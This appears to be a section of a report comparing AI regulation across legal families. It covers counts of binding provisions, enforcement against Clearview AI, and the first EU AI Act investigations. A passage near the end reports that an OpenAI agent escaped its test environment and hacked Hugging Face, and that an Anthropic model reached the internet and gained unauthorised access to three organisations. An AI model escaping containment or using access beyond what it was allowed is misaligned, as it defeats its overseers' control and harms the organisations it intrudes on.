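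The European Law Institute, a similar body founded in 2011 and based in Vienna, has mostly drafted provisions that a legislature could enact. Its 2022 model rules would require public authorities to assess the effects of an algorithmic system before using it, with public participation for high-risk systems. That year it published a complete draft of a new product liability directive that covered software, shortly before the Commission proposed its own. The Commission had been considering extending liability to software for years, so the institute's influence is hard to measure.

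The difference between the two bodies follows the traditional contrast between legal families, with exceptions. The American institute also helped write the Uniform Commercial Code, a draft statute for the states. Every state except Louisiana, which has a civil code, has enacted the code's article on sales. In Spain, a civil law country, the Supreme Court has used principles drafted by academics to interpret the civil code. The two institutes jointly wrote a set of principles on data transactions, completed in 2021.

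The form mainly affects how quickly a proposal can become law. If the American institute concluded that a hospital must test a triage system on children, a state's highest court could adopt that rule in its next suitable case, though only for that state. A European draft would need a Commission proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, but could then apply in 27 countries. Until then, a French court could not treat the draft as law, but the misranked child's parents could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done, and the court could find the hospital at fault under the civil code.

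## Which AI rules are written in statutes and which are enforced

No country is known to have enacted UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, and the Council of Europe's convention is not known to be in force. The AI rules that companies must follow therefore come from national lawmakers and the EU. Researchers have counted these rules much more thoroughly than they have studied how they are enforced.

### A count of provisions in twenty jurisdictions

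The most detailed count is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which Josephine Schwab and four colleagues published in August 2026. It covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which had a developer of the most capable models. Between 8 June and 30 July, the team searched for official texts on general-purpose AI and divided them into provisions, usually one per section. They recorded provisions on four subjects: assessing severe risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also noted when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

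Of the 382 provisions the team found in 101 texts, 85 (22 percent) were binding law in force. The EU had 26 binding provisions, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. The remaining 21 were in six other countries and a financial zone in Dubai. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, where the EU AI Act applies directly.

Rules on testing were the least likely to be binding. Only six of the 136 testing provisions were binding, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, applied to the company that built the model. The abstract, however, concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. That is closer to the truth than the count, because Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified in advance. South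 Korea does require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but it does not prescribe tests. The conclusion also applies only to the sample, which leaves out the United States and China.

Nearly half of the 144 public bodies in the mapping had enforcement powers, but those powers mostly belonged to older institutions. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four had enforcement powers, and one of those four existed only in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Absolute bans were also hard to enforce, since 27 of the 39 named no way of detecting a breach.

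The count has two weaknesses for comparing legal families. It understates the law of common law countries because it excludes court decisions. The team reasoned that a court interpreting a text does not create the obligation in it. That describes civil law theory fairly well, but common law courts do create duties, such as the duty not to make careless statements, under which Air Canada faced liability. The count also records a text's legal form but not its effect. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and an expert on the United Arab Emirates said that a bank ignoring the central bank's AI guidance would risk its licence.

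### General AI statutes by legal family

The table sorts these jurisdictions by legal family and adds the United States, China, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, marked with an asterisk. The EU has a single row as one lawmaker, so France and Germany are not listed separately. The UAE appears under civil law because its federal law is codified, although two of its financial zones use English common law.

| Jurisdiction | General AI statute | Binding provisions in the mapping | Penalties and orders so far |
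|---|---|---|---|
| **Common law** | | | |
| Australia | No | Some | A$343,500 court penalty for deepfake images, under online safety law |
| Canada (except Quebec) | No | Some | Orders against Clearview AI under privacy law |
| India | No | 1 | None known |
| Kenya | No, bill pending | 0 | None known |
| Nigeria | No, bill pending | 0 | None known |
| Singapore | No | Some | None known |
| United Kingdom | No | 12 | £50,000 fine on an AI "nudify" site, under online safety law |
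| United States* | No federal statute | Not covered | None known under California's SB 53; regulators have used older laws |
| **Civil law** | | | |
| European Union | Yes | 26 | None known under the AI Act |
| Brazil | No, bill pending | 18 | Judges ordered the removal of campaign deepfakes |
| Chile | No, bill pending | 0 | None known |
| Japan | Yes | 0 | None possible under the act |
| Peru | Yes | Some | None known |
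| South Korea | Yes | 8 | None known |
| Switzerland | No | 0 | None known |
| Taiwan | Yes | Some | None possible under the act |
| United Arab Emirates | No | 2, in a Dubai financial zone | None known |
| China* | No | Not covered | Action against more than 3,500 AI products in 2025 |
| Kazakhstan* | Yes | Not covered | None known |
| Vietnam* | Yes | Not covered | None known |
| **Mixed** | | | |
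| Israel | No | 0 | None known |
| South Africa | No | 0 | None known |

In the original sample, five of the nine civil law lawmakers have a general AI statute and none of the seven common law lawmakers does, as the theory of La Porta and his co-authors would predict. If legal family made no difference, chance would produce this result about 3 percent of the time, because all five lawmakers come from the civil law group in 126 of the 4,368 ways to choose five out of 16.

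That calculation is fragile. If Kenya and Nigeria passed their bills, the civil law group would still lead by five statutes to two, but chance would produce a lead at least that large about 29 percent of the time. The result also depends on what counts as a general statute. If only statutes with their own fines for companies counted, the five would shrink to the EU's and South Korea's, and two lawmakers chosen at random from the 16 would both have civil law systems 30 percent of the time.

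The sample has other limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from the sample. Legislatures copy each other, so the 16 jurisdictions are not independent. Adding countries can bias the sample further. Kazakhstan and Vietnam are in the table largely because they passed AI statutes, and choosing countries that way would make almost any theory about their legal family look better supported.

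The pattern disappears when binding rules of any kind are counted. Five of the seven common law lawmakers (Australia, Britain, Canada, India and Singapore) have at least one binding provision on general-purpose AI, as do five of the nine civil law lawmakers, or six with the Dubai zone. Some general statutes add nothing to this count. Japan has an AI act but no binding provisions in the mapping, and the binding provisions in Peru and Taiwan come from other laws. Legal family is therefore more closely related to the form of the legislation than to whether it is binding.

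### Binding rules without a general statute

China has no general AI statute, but its regulations are among the strictest for companies that offer chatbots to the public. Since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has needed a security assessment and a registration before launch. Under a technical document issued in 2024, the provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values". It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

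China, like the EU, requires AI evaluations, though they concern the content of answers much more than dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025 it has also required providers to label AI-generated content. China enforces its rules. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign. The regulator writes its own rules and removes products from the market without relying on courts.

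India has chosen guidelines over a new AI statute. Its binding rules apply to online platforms, which since February 2026 have had to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material quickly. A platform that fails to act can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, so the main sanction is the threat of a lawsuit. No platform is known to have lost this protection over the new AI rules.

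Australia considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but the government dropped the plan in December 2025 in favour of existing laws. Its online safety regulator has a binding standard that covers AI services capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The regulator formally warned a British company whose "nudify" tools had been used on Australian schoolchildren's photos, and the company withdrew the tools from Australia. The Federal Court also ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake images of women. Britain's media regulator fined the operator of another nudify site £50,000 for lacking age checks. All these cases involved AI, but the regulators relied on laws about online harm.

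Singapore mostly publishes tools and guidance. Its testing toolkit, AI Verify, lists specific technical attacks that companies can try on their own systems, but using it is voluntary. The main exceptions are narrow laws, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections.

By contrast, Taiwan passed a general statute in December 2025 that mainly sets principles and gives instructions to the government. A 2026 framework issued under it directs ministries to classify AI risks in 15 areas. Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, goes further by banning some uses and putting duties on the owners of high-risk systems. No penalty under the Kazakh law is publicly known.

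None of the Chinese, Indian, Australian or Singaporean rules described here would clearly require the supplier of the hypothetical hospital system to test it on children. The system is neither a public chatbot nor an online platform. Such a duty would most likely come from medical device law, as it would in Japan.

### Four rival explanations

EU countries share one AI statute, whatever their legal family. Common-law Ireland has the same AI Act as civil-law Germany, so the table counts the EU as one lawmaker.

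**Income** explains little about which jurisdictions have a general statute. In the original sample, four of the 12 high-income jurisdictions and one of the six others have one. One more statute in the poorer group would make the rates equal. The mapping also scored its countries on economic, technological and diplomatic weight. Japan ranked third but had no binding provisions, while Brazil ranked twelfth and had the most.

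The effect of language cannot be separated from that of legal family in this sample, because all seven common law jurisdictions legislate in English. Their lawyers can easily read each other's laws, and Britain, the traditional model for most of them, has not passed a general AI statute. Spamann's account of copying would therefore be enough to explain the gap. South Africa is some evidence that language matters, since it has no AI statute and publishes its laws in English, but has a mixed legal system.

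Having powerful AI companies at home does not determine how much a government regulates them. The mapping suggests that it could make governments more cautious about regulation, but South Korea has both a strong industry and binding duties. The two countries with the most advanced developers also regulate differently. China checks chatbots before launch, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

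Whether a country has a general AI statute depends on its government's decisions as well as its legal family. Canada would have had one if Bill C-27 had passed before the parliamentary session ended, and Chile might have had one if its 2026 government had kept its predecessor's bill.

Prabhakar and colleagues scored the AI policies of seven countries and the EU as written, and say that their method does not estimate how successfully the policies are enforced. A better test of enforcement is to compare how different jurisdictions treated one company that behaved the same way in all of them.

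### One face database and many regulators

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Its software turns each face into a numerical code. When a police officer uploads a photo of a stranger, the software looks for similar codes and returns matching pictures with links to their sources. Regulators in many countries have examined this database since 2020 and mostly concluded that it was unlawful.

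| Place | Legal family | Action | Sum imposed | Sum known to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Civil law | Fine and deletion order, 2022 | €20 million | None |
| Greece | Civil law | Fine and deletion order, 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | Civil law | Fine in 2022, further penalty in 2023 for ignoring the order | €25.2 million | None |
| Netherlands | Civil law | Fine and order to stop, 2024 | €30.5 million | None |
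| United Kingdom | Common law | Fine and deletion order, 2022, under appeal | About £7.5 million | None |
| Australia | Common law | Deletion order, 2021 | None | None |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Common law | Orders to stop and delete, 2021 | None | None |
| Quebec | Civil law | Order to stop and delete, 2021 | None | None |
| Illinois | Common law | Settlement limiting sales, 2022 | No damages | Reportedly $250,000 agreed for legal costs |

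The four EU authorities imposed €95.7 million in total and are not known to have collected any of it. Italy, Greece and France each set the original fine at €20 million because that is the GDPR's maximum for a serious breach by a company with less than €500 million in turnover. The Dutch authority reached a higher total by fining several breaches separately. Civil law did not make fines inevitable, since the authorities in Austria and Hamburg found GDPR violations without fining the company.

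In Canada and Australia, the regulators' powers explain the absence of fines better than legal family does. The Canadian provincial regulators could not fine companies in 2021. Quebec's regulator gained that power only in 2023, under Law 25, so its order, like those of its common law neighbours, carried no fine. Australia's privacy commissioner could have asked a court for a penalty but did not, and in 2024 decided to take no further action. Canadian courts have since supported the regulators. Alberta's Court of Appeal ruled that Clearview had breached the province's privacy law, following similar decisions in Quebec and British Columbia in 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*).

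In Britain, Clearview is contesting whether the law applies to it at all. The GDPR covers a company outside the territory if it monitors the behaviour of people inside it. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal allowed part of the regulator's appeal in October 2025. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the three questions before the judges:

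- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients
- whether its work for foreign governments takes it outside the law

Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, replies that only governments can claim state immunity, and that the third question does not arise if Clearview does the monitoring itself. No judgment is publicly known. The court is interpreting both the EU regulation and the British version, so its reasoning could persuade judges on the continent but would not bind them.

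Even a final victory would not guarantee payment. Clearview has no known office or assets in Britain or the EU, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines. The Italian authority could seize money from an Italian company that ignored a fine, but it cannot do so in New York.

Clearview made its most visible concession in its home country, the United States. A 2008 Illinois statute requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans and lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under it, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to its database and not to serve Illinois police for five years. An American court can punish the company if it breaks the agreement.

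A separate class action has produced no money for the people in the photos. Clearview could not afford large damages, so the parties agreed that the class would receive a 23 percent stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. A federal appeals court set the deal aside in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges objected because nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to its "meager" benefits. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that they also thought the deal mainly preserved the lawyers' chance of a large payment later.

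The Illinois remedy combined a statute with private lawsuits, so it was neither purely judge-made nor typical of a common law jurisdiction. The British fine remains unpaid. The company's location and small turnover explain the unpaid penalties better than the legal family of the countries that imposed them.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned building face databases by untargeted scraping. Its maximum fine is higher than the GDPR's, but that would not make a fine easier to collect from a company with no assets in Europe.

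### The first investigations under the EU AI Act

The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, require changes and restrict its sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

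Two incidents from the summer are the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by The Next Web.

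Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission is asking developers of the most advanced models about security, evaluation by outsiders and the monitoring of how people use the models. One security question is whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. It has not accused either company of breaking the Act.

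The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument for a narrow exemption is that if testing were always exempt, a developer could ignore the danger of a model escaping until the model went on sale. The argument for a broad exemption is that legislators deliberately regulated products and not laboratories, and a court should not impose a fine for conduct that the text excludes.

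The EU's courts would settle the question for all 27 member states. OpenAI and Anthropic sell widely in Europe and would have much more to lose than Clearview by ignoring a fine. The Commission's cases could therefore lead to the first large fine paid for breaking a general AI statute, unless the exemption stops them.

National authorities enforce most of the other rules, including the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Some regulators, like Ireland's, had to wait for a national law before they could act. Finland's authorities received their powers in January 2026, and Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in February. Finland and Germany both have civil law systems, so legal family does not explain the delay. A worker in Dublin whose employer used banned emotion recognition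 software in 2025 could complain to a regulator Ireland had already named, but that regulator could not fine the employer under the Act.
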